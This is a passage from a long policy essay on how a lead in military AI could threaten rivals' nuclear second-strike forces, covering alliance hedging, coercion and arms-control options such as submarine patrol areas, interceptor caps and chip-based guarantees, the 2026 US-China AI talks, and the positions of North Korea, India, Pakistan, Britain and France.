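American allies would also be in more danger. A rival that could no longer reach the United States might threaten Tokyo or Berlin instead, because shorter-range missiles are more numerous and don't have to fly as far. An ally could want American protection and still fear that an American attack would bring retaliation on its own cities. It might refuse to let its bases be used for a first strike, or seek nuclear protection that didn't depend on Washington.

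Some American allies have already begun hedging for reasons other than AI, mostly fear of Russia and China and doubts about American reliability. In March 2026, President Macron announced a French policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House. In their statement that May, Russia and China complained about pro-nuclear remarks in Europe and about Japanese politicians who, they said, wanted nuclear weapons. A larger American lead in AI would reduce allies' doubts about America's ability to protect them, but not about its willingness to do so.

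### Whether a coalition would deter a strike

Russia and China could share warning data and AI models within months and for little money. The bigger drawback is that each would be exposed to the other's conflicts, China to Russia's war in Ukraine and Russia to a war over Taiwan. Suppose again that a month of severe crisis carries a 1.5% risk that a frightened state launches by mistake. If the crisis spreads to a second state with the same risk, the chance that at least one launches by mistake is about 3%. A shared warning network could raise that further, because a false alarm in one capital would spread to the other unless each checked it separately.

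A leader that saw a coalition forming might also attack before the coalition was ready. In the earlier example, the leader's risk of retaliation is 30% if it attacks an isolated rival now and up to 51% once the rival has a reliable partner. This would give the leader a reason to hurry only if it already wanted to attack and was willing to accept a 30% risk of nuclear retaliation. Most governments would reject both risks. The danger of an early attack is greatest if the leader's odds of success are much better than 70% and the partners announce their alliance years before their submarines, radars and forces are ready to support it.

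Secret technical help avoids most of this danger. If Russia helps China build a submarine that is harder to find, the leader becomes less able to disarm China, whether or not anyone believes Russia would fight to defend China. Secrecy would reduce the deterrent value of the help somewhat, but neither country would have to promise to risk its own cities for the other.

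## Accommodation and negotiated limits

A rival that can't protect its second strike in time may have to live with the AI leader's advantage. It could concede some of what the leader wants, or negotiate limits by offering something in return for the leader's restraint. A government can make concessions on its own in a day, but limits require the leader's agreement and some way for each side to check that the other is complying.

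### What a rival would give up

The mildest form of accommodation is tacit restraint. A rival might quietly fly fewer bomber patrols near the leader's coast or stop arming the leader's enemies. It could go further and concede a single dispute, for example by pulling its troops back from a contested border. At the extreme, it could accept the leader's terms in general and let the leader decide which alliances it joins and how many missiles it keeps.

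Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that there is a limit to how far a nuclear state can be coerced, because a government pressured over its territory or survival may risk nuclear war. Beijing regards Taiwan as its territory, so the dispute most likely to set China against the United States is also one of the hardest for China to concede. A rival would probably also refuse to surrender its remaining nuclear weapons. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

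A country whose lead in AI let it disarm its rival would have less to fear from pressing that rival on these matters. But a government that expected to be overthrown would have little to lose by firing whatever nuclear weapons survived.

Even a small concession can be a mistake if it invites more demands. Suppose refusing a demand carries a 5% risk of a war that would do the rival 100 units of harm, for an expected harm of 5, and yielding does 3 units of harm. Yielding is the better choice if the leader makes only one demand. If it makes a similar demand every year, ten years of yielding do 30 units of harm, and the rival would have done better to refuse at the start if that would have ended the demands.

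### Whether superiority wins crises

In 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two studies that seem to contradict each other on whether nuclear superiority helps a state get its way.

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states up to 2001, divided into 52 observations, one for each state facing each nuclear opponent. The state with more warheads achieved its main goals a little over half the time, compared with less than one time in five for the state with fewer. Kroenig argues that this is because a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept a greater risk of one.

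In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 threats from 1918 to 2001 that demanded another state change its behaviour, for instance by giving up territory. About a fifth of the threats by nuclear states succeeded, compared with about a third of those by non-nuclear states. After adjusting for other differences, they found no significant advantage from having nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear weapons help a state defend what it has but are poor tools for taking more, because what it would gain is rarely worth a nuclear attack.

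The two studies mostly measure different things. Kroenig counts a state as winning if it protects what it already has, while Sechser and Fuhrmann leave out purely defensive threats. In Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, nuclear states also made most of their threats against countries without nuclear weapons.

Each study has a weakness that favours its conclusion. Kroenig's 52 observations contain much less information than 52 separate crises would, because each pair of opponents appears twice and one side's victory is usually the other's defeat. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data may understate the value of superiority, because a weak state that expects to lose may give way before anyone threatens it. Only the harder cases would then appear in the data.

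Neither study tests the situation an AI leader would create. Kroenig compares arsenal sizes, so a state with 5,000 warheads counts as superior to one with 2,000 even though the first could not disarm the second. The individual cases are more informative because some of the weaker states were vulnerable to a disarming strike.

### States that were vulnerable and states that were only behind

In October 1962, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles on its own territory that could reach the United States, and most were slow to fuel and poorly protected. The United States had thousands of warheads it could deliver to the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev had sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba partly to narrow that gap, and he agreed to remove them 12 days after President Kennedy learned of them.

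Kroenig counts the Cuban missile crisis as a win for nuclear superiority. But the United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, and it made concessions. In exchange for the Soviet withdrawal, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy was also cautious despite his advantage. General Maxwell Taylor told him that an air strike could destroy at most 90% of the known missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy chose a blockade instead. His choice supports Winter-Levy's view that a small surviving force can deter an attack, at least before a war has begun.

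The Soviet Union didn't make concession a lasting policy. After the Cuban crisis, a senior Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. By about 1970, the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The build-up had begun before the crisis, so Cuba wasn't its only cause, but the case shows how a rival might yield to gain time.

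China lived with a small, vulnerable nuclear force for much longer and made only narrow concessions to stronger opponents. It entered border talks under Soviet threats in 1969 but kept its claims, and a 1991 agreement gave it the island the two armies had fought over. After China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. China ended its exercises after Taiwan's election but kept its claim to Taiwan.

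North Korea has refused to give up its nuclear weapons even though the American economy is roughly a thousand times larger than its own. After President Trump threatened it with "fire and fury" in August 2017, it tested its most powerful bomb and then an intercontinental missile. It paused long-range tests in 2018, but a summit in Hanoi collapsed the next year over how much of its programme it would trade for sanctions relief.

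| Case | Could its opponent have disarmed it? | What it yielded | What it kept or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962 | Possibly, for weapons that could reach the United States, but not for those aimed at Europe | Its missiles in Cuba | A friendly government in Cuba and the removal of American missiles from Turkey |
| China, 1969 | Possibly | Agreement to border talks | Its claims and its weapons |
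| Soviet Union, 1973 | No, it only had fewer warheads | A threat to send troops to Egypt | The rescue of Egypt's encircled army, which Washington also wanted |
| China, 1996 | Probably | Its missile firings near Taiwan | Its claim to Taiwan |
| North Korea, 2017–19 | Uncertain, and it could also shell Seoul | Long-range tests, for a time | All its weapons |

The vulnerable states made concessions they could tolerate, and none gave up its government, its weapons or territory it held. These cases are limited evidence about a state that leads in AI, because none of the opponents was confident that it could destroy every weapon. A state with that confidence might demand much more.

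### Gottemoeller's case for talks

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of the New START treaty, argues that nuclear states should discuss the vulnerability of their second strikes before it becomes acute. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (Gottemoeller, 2021), she expects the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to lose the ability to hide their weapons at about the same time, 20 to 25 years after the paper's publication. She thinks they will reach "transparency parity", in which each can find the others' forces, because they will all compete for the same sensors and software.

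Gottemoeller suggests that equal vulnerability under transparency parity might be stabilising, since any new missile would be exposed as soon as a state deployed it. That seems too optimistic, because both sides could be in the position of the state in the earlier example, which could disarm its enemy and had reason to attack once it put the chance of being attacked above 12.5%. She recognises that both would have to keep their forces on high alert.

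A large lead in AI would also break the assumption that all states would lose concealment at the same time. Gottemoeller expects risky differences between states during the transition, and a fast-moving leader could make them much larger. But she suggests measures that don't depend on parity, including a promise not to target second-strike forces, steps to make those forces more predictable, and limits on technologies and weapons.

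### Submarines and patrol areas

A promise not to target certain weapons is almost impossible to check. In 1994, the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other, but either could have restored the old targets within minutes. A ban on trailing missile submarines would be more useful because it limits what ships do. The AI leader would keep its attack submarines and drones away from the rival's missile submarines. In return, the rival could do the same or take its land-based missiles off high alert.

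A navy can't reliably tell when someone is following its submarines, so it would miss some violations of an agreement not to follow them. Protected patrol areas would be easier to check. The AI leader would keep its submarines and drones out of agreed waters, such as part of the Barents Sea, and the rival would watch those waters with its own ships and seabed sensors. In exchange, the rival might agree to keep its attack submarines away from the leader's coast.

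The drawback of a protected area is that the leader knows where to look. In the earlier example, an attacker needed about 88,000 magnetic detectors to cover 10 million square kilometres. If the submarines stayed within one million square kilometres, it would need only about 8,800. An agreement would also be much harder to reach in the South China Sea, where closing waters to American submarines would help China in a war over Taiwan and alarm other countries that claim parts of the sea.

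### Interceptors and satellites

Missile defence is the only area where the United States has accepted a strict limit before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty originally allowed each side 200 interceptors at two sites, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to 100 at one. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite because the silos and large radars were hard to hide.

A cap can make a big difference to a state that has already lost most of its missiles. In the earlier example, 13 Chinese missiles survived a first strike, and each American interceptor had a 55% chance of success. The chance of stopping all 13 depends on the number of interceptors:

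| Interceptors | Chance of stopping all 13 missiles |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6% |
| 44 (the present number) | 38% |
| 88 | 94% |

On these numbers, a cap would be difficult to agree on, because a defence that Washington considered modest protection against North Korea could stop most of the missiles China had left after a first strike. A cap would probably also have to cover interceptors in space, so the United States would have to give up much of Golden Dome. In exchange, China could accept a limit on its intercontinental missiles. Washington would like that limit, but it would leave China more exposed if the United States later broke the agreement.

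Surveillance satellites are easy to count, but defining which ones a treaty should limit is difficult. A radar satellite that follows missile launchers can also map floods, and private companies own many of the best imaging satellites. MacDonald estimates that tracking launchers takes at least 50 radar satellites, so a cap well below that number would probably leave launchers time to hide. The rival could count the satellites by watching the sky, but it might miss radar receivers on ordinary communications satellites.

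Arms control also needs satellites. Treaty parties have traditionally promised not to interfere with the satellites that monitor compliance, and Gottemoeller suggests extending that promise to newer sensors. This would make treaties easier to verify, but it could stop a rival from jamming the same satellites to protect its launchers.

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty partly solved this problem. Several times a year, each side could ask the other to display a base's mobile launchers in the open within 12 hours. Satellites could count the launchers before they drove away. Twelve hours later, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be 480 km away, and by the earlier formula an attacker would need about 9,200 warheads to cover the area. A treaty can therefore let each side count the other's launchers without helping it attack them, as long as satellites don't watch continuously between displays.

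### Limits on AI and computing

Limits on AI could slow the research that produces new ways of finding weapons. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, describe two kinds of promise an AI leader could make. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the computing power used to train a model, cap their total data-centre capacity, share their best models, or give each bloc the power to switch off many of the other's chips. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep advancing but assure other states that it wasn't undermining their nuclear deterrents.

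Both could rely on a small, tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. The processor would record what the chip had done and could confirm to outsiders, for example, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the model or its data. In a stricter version, the chip would not run calculations that broke the rules. Two countries that distrusted each other could each supply a processor for the chip, which would lock itself if the processors' outputs differed.

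Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and test finished chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in 1,000 in detail, which would give a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised chips but only about a 10% chance of detecting a batch of 100. Training the largest models takes so many chips that cheating on that scale would be hard to hide. But software that recognises missile launchers might need only a few chips and could run on older ones without the extra processor.

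A cap on computing is therefore a poor way to stop a known tracking method, but it could help a rival by delaying new ones. In the earlier model, a rival that took one year to counter each method was always exposed if a new one arrived every year. If the cap lengthened that interval to three years, the rival would be exposed only a third of the time.

Verification is less mature for AI than for missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). No comparable measurement can yet show what a neural network might do. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for binding limits on military AI and that states could start by exchanging information.

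### A promise not to undermine deterrence

A sovereignty guarantee would address a rival's fear most directly, but it would be extremely hard to verify. Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could restrict foreseeable technologies, such as advanced missile defence. To rule out unforeseen ones, inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie speculate that such monitoring could become possible if AI systems on monitored chips did most of the research, but a government would then be letting its rival check its most secret military work.

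Timing also favours the leader, which might be so far ahead by the time an unforeseen technology appeared that the rival could do little about a broken promise. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect weaker states to push for balance-of-power guarantees early, while they still have military and economic leverage, and expect the leaders to prefer sovereignty guarantees.

They also model whether two blocs would keep an agreement on AI. If each values winning the race at no more than 1.5 times the present balance, and breaking the agreement first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning, a 10% risk of catastrophe may be enough to keep both in. A simplified version shows what this depends on. Let the present balance be worth 1, victory $V$, and defeat or catastrophe 0. If the side that defects wins with probability $w$ when no catastrophe occurs, it should keep the agreement when the risk of catastrophe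 $k$ satisfies

$$k > 1 - \frac{1}{wV}.$$

With $V = 1.5$ and $w = 0.75$, the threshold is about 11%, close to their figure, but it rises to 30% if the leader is 95% likely to win. Such agreements are thus most stable between near-equals and least stable when one side's lead is large enough to threaten the other's second strike.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe is valued at −5 instead of 0, even a leader with a 95% chance of winning should keep the agreement once the risk passes about 7%. A leader who thinks the race could end in nuclear war has much more reason to accept limits than one who thinks the worst outcome is coming second.

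### Whether the leader has a reason to sign

One objection to negotiated limits is that a state about to gain nuclear primacy has no reason to bargain it away. President Trump has given little sign that he wants to. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

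But the leader would also suffer from its rivals' attempts to protect themselves. A frightened rival might launch on a false alarm, sabotage the leader's data centres or use nuclear weapons early in a war. If a limit reduces the chance of nuclear war by $\Delta r$, and such a war would do the leader harm $H$, the leader should accept the limit when $\Delta r\,H$ exceeds the value of what it gives up.

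In the earlier example, a month of severe crisis carried a 1.5% risk that a rival would launch by mistake. Suppose the leader stops following the rival's submarines, the rival stops launching on warning, and the risk falls to 0.5%. If the leader values avoiding nuclear war at 100, the agreement is worth 1 to it in that month. That could easily justify giving up some submarine patrols, but not a lead in AI that the leader values at 20. The objection is therefore fairly strong against broad limits on AI but much weaker against narrow limits on how the leader hunts nuclear weapons.

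The history of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty supports both sides of the argument about negotiated limits. The United States accepted the treaty when the Soviet Union could have countered American defences with many more missiles. It withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker. A rival's best time to negotiate is while it can still make primacy hard to obtain.

Even a willing leader would have trouble designing a fair exchange. It could offer to switch off its tracking software if the rival stored its warheads away from its missiles. But the leader could restart the software in minutes, while the rival might need days to put the warheads back on its missiles. The rival should ask instead for limits on satellites and interceptors, which take the leader months or years to replace.

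### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

At a summit in late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the talks to begin by November. The two governments also agreed on a direct line for AI emergencies, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

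On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what Washington wanted from the talks. The two countries would compare ways of testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep humans in command, and alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue.

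That meeting, on 19 November, produced little detail. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is less specific, reporting that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese side also said the two countries would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Neither government is known to have published results from a separate session of the AI dialogue.

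Nothing announced so far limits the use of AI to find missiles or submarines. The alert channel could still help in a crisis. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese military network by accident, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that an attack on its warning system hadn't begun. But an attacker would offer the same explanation, so a message would be much more convincing if the sender also shut the system down in a way the other side could see.

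The two governments are negotiating while they compete. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent says the agreement on human involvement is separate from that competition. Chinese officials may find that separation hard to accept, because the chip rules are meant to preserve the American lead that would threaten China's second strike.

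The three-way nuclear talks with Putin on the same day were equally cautious. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) calls the agreements modest and notes that China has less reason to accept limits while its arsenal is far smaller. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three countries. He did not repeat China's condition that the United States and Russia make large cuts first, but he may not have dropped it, since Kang describes China as still insisting on it.

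Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI in nuclear forces than about traditional arms control. It argues that militaries adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to remain relevant for years, and that negotiators can refer to commercial testing standards that are already partly public. This is convincing for general-purpose models but less so for tracking software, which governments develop in secret and test against data they will never share. The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI in command systems from taking actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Firebreaks would make accidents less likely without requiring either side to reveal which of the other's nuclear forces it can find.

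### How long it takes and what it risks

The table gives rough judgements, except for the time for a treaty, which is based on the two and a half years it took to negotiate the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

| Measure | Time needed | Main cost | What others can see | Effect on the risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit restraint | Days | Less influence abroad | Very little, so the leader may not notice | Slightly lower |
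| Concession on one dispute | Days to months | The matter in dispute, and a reputation for yielding | Usually everything, though parts can stay secret | Lower at first, higher if it invites more demands |
| Accepting the leader's terms | Months to years | Independence | Almost everything | Low if the whole government complies, very high if the army resists |
| Alert channel | Weeks | Almost nothing | That it exists | Slightly lower |
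| Limits on hunting submarines | Months to years | The leader's ability to sink them early in a war | Some violations, more in protected areas | Lower, especially in a conventional war at sea |
| Caps on interceptors or satellites | Two years or more | Weaker defence or surveillance for the leader | Numbers, but not always purpose | Lower if rivals relax their launch postures in return |
| Guarantees built into AI chips | Several years | New chips, inspections and some secrecy | What the chips report | Uncertain, because a hidden flaw could suddenly favour one side |

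A treaty could easily arrive too late. If talks take two and a half years and the leader develops a new tracking method through software work in the first six months, the rival is exposed for about two years. The rival would have to keep hiding and dispersing its weapons while it negotiated, and the leader might take those precautions as a sign of bad faith. Both sides could reduce that danger by restraining their forces before the treaty was ready. For example, the leader could keep its attack submarines out of the rival's home waters for a month, and the rival could leave its launchers in their garrisons for as long as the submarines stayed away.

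## How the smaller nuclear states would respond

Better tracking would threaten several smaller arsenals before it threatened Russia's or China's. A small nuclear state has fewer weapons for an attacker to find and usually less land to hide them on. If its enemy is next door, missiles can arrive within minutes. A small state also has less money for countermeasures, so it can't try them all at once.

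Mobile launchers are much harder to destroy in a large country. If each warhead destroys launchers within 5 km, as in the earlier examples, about 1,500 warheads could cover all of North Korea, ignoring overlap, and the United States has more than that deployed. The same calculation gives about 10,000 warheads for Pakistan and more than 120,000 for China. An attacker is unlikely to bombard an entire country, but one that knew only the launchers' rough positions could make up for poor tracking much more easily in North Korea than in China.

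| State | Nearest threat | What an attacker must destroy | Warning | Control over launch | Protecting ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | American and South Korean forces at its border | Tunnels and an unknown number of launchers | Old radars, no known warning satellites | Kim Jong Un, with a plan in case he is cut off | Treaties with Russia and China |
| Pakistan | India, next door | 126 launchers and up to 78 airfields | Radars, no known warning satellites | Central, with warheads in storage in peacetime | No nuclear ally, though China supplies weapons |
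| India | Pakistan next door, China across the Himalayas | 88 launchers, 48 fighters and three submarines | Radars, no known warning satellites | Central and increasingly digital | None |
| Britain | Russia, well over 1,000 km away | As few as one submarine at sea, plus a few fixed sites | Its own radar and American data | Prime minister, then commanders with sealed letters | United States and France |
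| France | Russia, well over 1,000 km away | As few as one submarine at sea, plus a few bases | Mostly allied data | President | United States, through NATO |

### North Korea

North Korea would probably be the first state to lose its second strike, if it has one. In August 2024 state media showed 250 new launchers for short-range missiles, though outsiders don't know how many have missiles, let alone nuclear warheads. Its intercontinental force is much smaller. North Korea has also fired missiles from a train, a silo and a reservoir, and Perry World House sees no sign that it wants to slow down.

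North Korean missile crews can shelter in tunnels and come out only to fire. Suppose a liquid-fuelled missile needs an hour in the open before launch and a newer solid-fuelled one needs ten minutes. If a satellite passes every two hours, it has a 50% chance of catching the first crew outside and about an 8% chance of catching the second. Continuous coverage would catch both, but ten minutes would leave little time to hit the second launcher.

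A weakened North Korean force would also face the 44 American interceptors. Suppose North Korea has 20 working intercontinental missiles with one warhead each, and each interceptor has a 55% chance of destroying its target. If North Korea fires all 20 before it is attacked, the United States has about a 2% chance of stopping every one. If only two survive a first strike and North Korea fires them, the United States will almost certainly stop both.

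This gives Kim a reason to fire early if he is sure an attack is coming. As with other rivals, limited use would probably serve him better than firing everything. He could threaten Seoul, or fire a few shorter-range missiles at the ports and airfields that an invasion would need.

North Korea passed a law in September 2022 that makes early nuclear use easier to justify. Its 2013 law covered retaliation and attacks by a hostile nuclear state. According to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*, the new law also permits a pre-emptive strike if North Korea detects an imminent attack, even a non-nuclear one, on its leadership or nuclear command. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists further conditions, including an imminent attack on important strategic targets. These targets presumably include mobile launchers, so a conventional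 attack on them could lead to nuclear use.

North Korea's nuclear law leaves the decision to launch with Kim. But if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

A person rather than a computer might still order an "automatic" launch. The analyst Ankit Panda suggested that a senior official might take over if Kim died, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. Kim could instead give lower commanders authority during a crisis, but analysts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* thought this could cause a catastrophic miscalculation. A single successor seems more likely, because a ruler who insists on sole authority has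 little reason to trust dozens of officers with it. North Korea is still an obvious candidate for automation if Horowitz is right that states unsure of their second strike take more risks with AI.

The trigger in the law is more worrying than the word "automatically". An attack only has to endanger the command system, whereas Perimeter, by most accounts, requires signs of a nuclear explosion. A cyberattack or an unexplained radio failure during a war might therefore be enough. The threat gives Washington and Seoul a good reason not to target Kim. If they decided to target him anyway, it would also give them a reason to attack his launchers at the same time.

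### India's interest in counterforce

Pakistan's most immediate threat is India. In *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2019), the political scientists Clary and Narang argue that India is developing options to destroy Pakistan's longer-range nuclear weapons, despite its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

India has struggled with how to respond to militants whom it accuses Pakistan of supporting. Militants attacked India's parliament in 2001 and Mumbai in 2008, and India held back from war both times, partly for fear of nuclear escalation. In 2011 Pakistan tested the Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile meant to stop an Indian invasion. India officially threatens massive retaliation for any nuclear attack, but it is hard to believe that India would destroy Pakistani cities in response to a nuclear strike on Indian tanks inside Pakistan. Smaller retaliation would leave Pakistan able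 to destroy Indian cities. Some Indian officials are therefore drawn to striking the few dozen Pakistani weapons that could reach those cities.

Clary and Narang cite statements by retired officials, including B.S. Nagal, a former commander of India's nuclear forces, who wrote in 2019 that India would need to track Pakistan's weapons in real time, day and night and in all weather. They also note that the resolution of India's best satellite images improved from about 6 metres in 2003 to 0.65 metres in 2018, and that its newer Israeli drones can loiter over almost any part of Pakistan. Former officers said that some of India's missiles could be ready within minutes.

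A paper from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls this evidence circumstantial and notes that the argument contradicts much earlier work on Indian doctrine. India also needs better satellites and missiles to deter China. Clary and Narang respond that accurate weapons are expensive for a country with a tight defence budget, and that the government declined to disown the officials' statements. Their evidence shows that India has bought much of what it would need for a counterforce strike, but not that any Indian government has adopted a plan to carry one out.

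### How Pakistan could survive a strike

In a crisis, Pakistan could multiply India's targets by dispersing its nuclear-capable aircraft, which normally use four airfields. Clary and Narang count 11 main air bases, 24 other airfields with long runways, and 43 with shorter runways that some of the aircraft might be able to use. Hitting each main base with two warheads and each of the other airfields with one would take 89 warheads. India has about 190, so it would have about 101 left for Pakistan's 126 land-based launchers, even if it kept none for China.

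Pakistan could also build decoys cheaply, since a missile launcher is little more than a modified lorry. India might have to use warheads on tunnels that turned out to be empty. Parking aircraft around the edge of a base can also reduce losses. In an American study from 1954, this cut the share of bombers lost to a 40-kiloton explosion from 80% to 22%.

Clary and Narang estimate that if India destroyed 90% of Pakistan's longer-range weapons, perhaps five would remain. India could try to stop those with its missile defences, but they doubt that the defences could reliably stop even that few. To overwhelm such defences, Pakistan has tested the Ababeel, a missile with several warheads, but India could destroy several warheads at once by hitting its launcher.

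Pakistan's plan for putting nuclear weapons at sea has a similar drawback. In January 2017 it tested the Babur-3, a submarine-launched cruise missile with a range of 450 km. The missile can't reach any major Indian city from Pakistani waters, so a submarine would have to leave the protection of the coast to threaten one. The submarines also carry conventional weapons, which would make them targets in a conventional war. India would have a strong incentive to attack them in port before they could disperse.

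Clary and Narang conclude that Pakistan can probably disperse and enlarge its forces faster than India can develop a reliable disarming strike. But dispersal means moving nuclear weapons around a country where militants might try to steal them. The Nasr is especially hard to control because it has to be close to the front, where its crews might want permission to fire before Indian troops overran them.

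### What the May 2025 conflict showed

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Perry World House notes that Indian airstrikes reached deep inside Pakistan, which is rare between nuclear-armed states. India struck several air bases, including Mushaf at Sargodha, which analysts associate with nuclear-capable aircraft. Pakistan replied with conventional missiles and drones, and the fighting stopped on 10 May.

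The conflict showed that India could damage fixed bases without nuclear weapons, and that such attacks wouldn't automatically provoke a nuclear response. It revealed little about whether India could find mobile launchers, because there is no public evidence that India tried. Indian ground forces didn't invade, so the conflict didn't test Pakistan's threat to use the Nasr.

Rumours also spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha. The Indian air force denied it. In a longer war, Pakistani commanders might be unable to tell whether strikes on airfields were part of the conventional campaign or the start of a disarming attack.

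### If someone sold India better surveillance

India wouldn't have to develop AI-based tracking itself. It has already bought a radar satellite from Israel, and it can buy commercial images. The United States might offer a tracking service to help India against China, and India could use the same service against Pakistan.

Pakistan would have much less time to react if India bought a finished service. If India could connect it to its forces in six months, while Pakistan took a year to notice and another six months to respond, Pakistan would be exposed for a year.

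India's ability to hit moving launchers would depend heavily on how quickly the seller delivered the data. India's warheads are probably smaller than American ones, so suppose each destroys a launcher within 2 km instead of 5 km. If a launcher drives at 40 km/h and its position is 15 minutes old when the warhead lands, India needs about 25 warheads to cover the area the launcher could have reached, but only one if the position is three minutes old. A seller that delayed its images by an hour could help India watch for an invasion while giving it little help against moving launchers. However, the delayed images would still reveal garrisons and the crews' habits, and Pakistan couldn't verify the delay.

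Pakistan would probably assume that its second strike was at risk. It could shoot at drones, jam satellites and disperse its nuclear forces earlier in a crisis, and it would almost certainly ask China for help. In July 2025 India's deputy army chief claimed that China had given Pakistan live information on Indian deployments during the May conflict. Pakistan's army chief denied that Pakistan had received outside help. If the claim was true, both sides may already expect a more powerful partner to watch the battlefield for them.

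Giving India and Pakistan the same service for tracking each other's launchers wouldn't make them equally safe. India has about four times as much land as Pakistan, so its launchers would be harder to follow, and it has a stronger conventional army. Both countries would also have more reason to act first in a crisis.

The AI leader could unintentionally increase the threat to smaller nuclear states. If American tracking of China's nuclear forces leads China to build more missiles, India may build more to deter China, and Pakistan will see that India's new missiles can also reach Pakistani bases.

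### British and French submarines

Britain and France have little reason to fear an American lead in AI as long as they remain American allies. They would worry more about Russia matching any American ability to find submarines. Bracken argues that no technological advantage lasts long because others copy it or find something better. The United States could help by testing whether it can find British and French submarines and telling both countries what made the submarines detectable.

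France is already enlarging its arsenal, but for reasons other than AI. President Macron announced the increase on 2 March 2026 at the Île Longue submarine base (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République*, 2026). It is the first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026). Macron cited competitors' improving defences, the rise of regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries, and the risk of proliferation. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, its minister, Catherine Vautrin, also pointed to cooperation between Russia, North Korea and China.

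These reasons don't include submarines becoming easier to find. Macron said France's submarines guarantee a permanent ability to strike. More warheads wouldn't help if Russia sank the submarine carrying them.

France hasn't announced any additional submarines or aircraft. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, explains that France can make the new warheads from recycled material, with production expected by about 2030. It could load them onto submarine missiles or build more air-launched missiles. The air-launched option would better protect France against improved submarine detection, since it wouldn't put more warheads on the same few submarines.

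Macron also plans to let French nuclear-capable aircraft disperse across Europe in a crisis, forming an "archipelago of forces" (Breaking Defense, *Macron calls to increase French nuclear arsenal*, 2026). Fayet says this could include aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, but not permanent storage of the weapons abroad. Ifri, the French institute that published her analysis, notes that Macron didn't explicitly mention sending warheads. The aircraft would have to leave their home bases before an attack, so the plan depends on early warning. France and Germany are developing a joint warning system, but Fayet says the work has barely begun.

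### More submarines, aircraft or land-based launchers

If submarines became easier to find, aircraft would probably protect France or Britain better than more submarines would. Suppose Russia has a 90% chance of sinking the one submarine at sea. A second submarine with the same odds would raise the chance that some of the force survives from 10% to 19%, while aircraft with a 30% chance of surviving would raise it to 37%. As with missile launchers, a second submarine would add even less if one sensing method could expose both.

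Keeping a second submarine permanently at sea would also be very expensive, because Britain and France each need about four to keep one on patrol. Either could send out an extra submarine for a few months, as France reportedly did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the crews and boats would need time in port afterwards.

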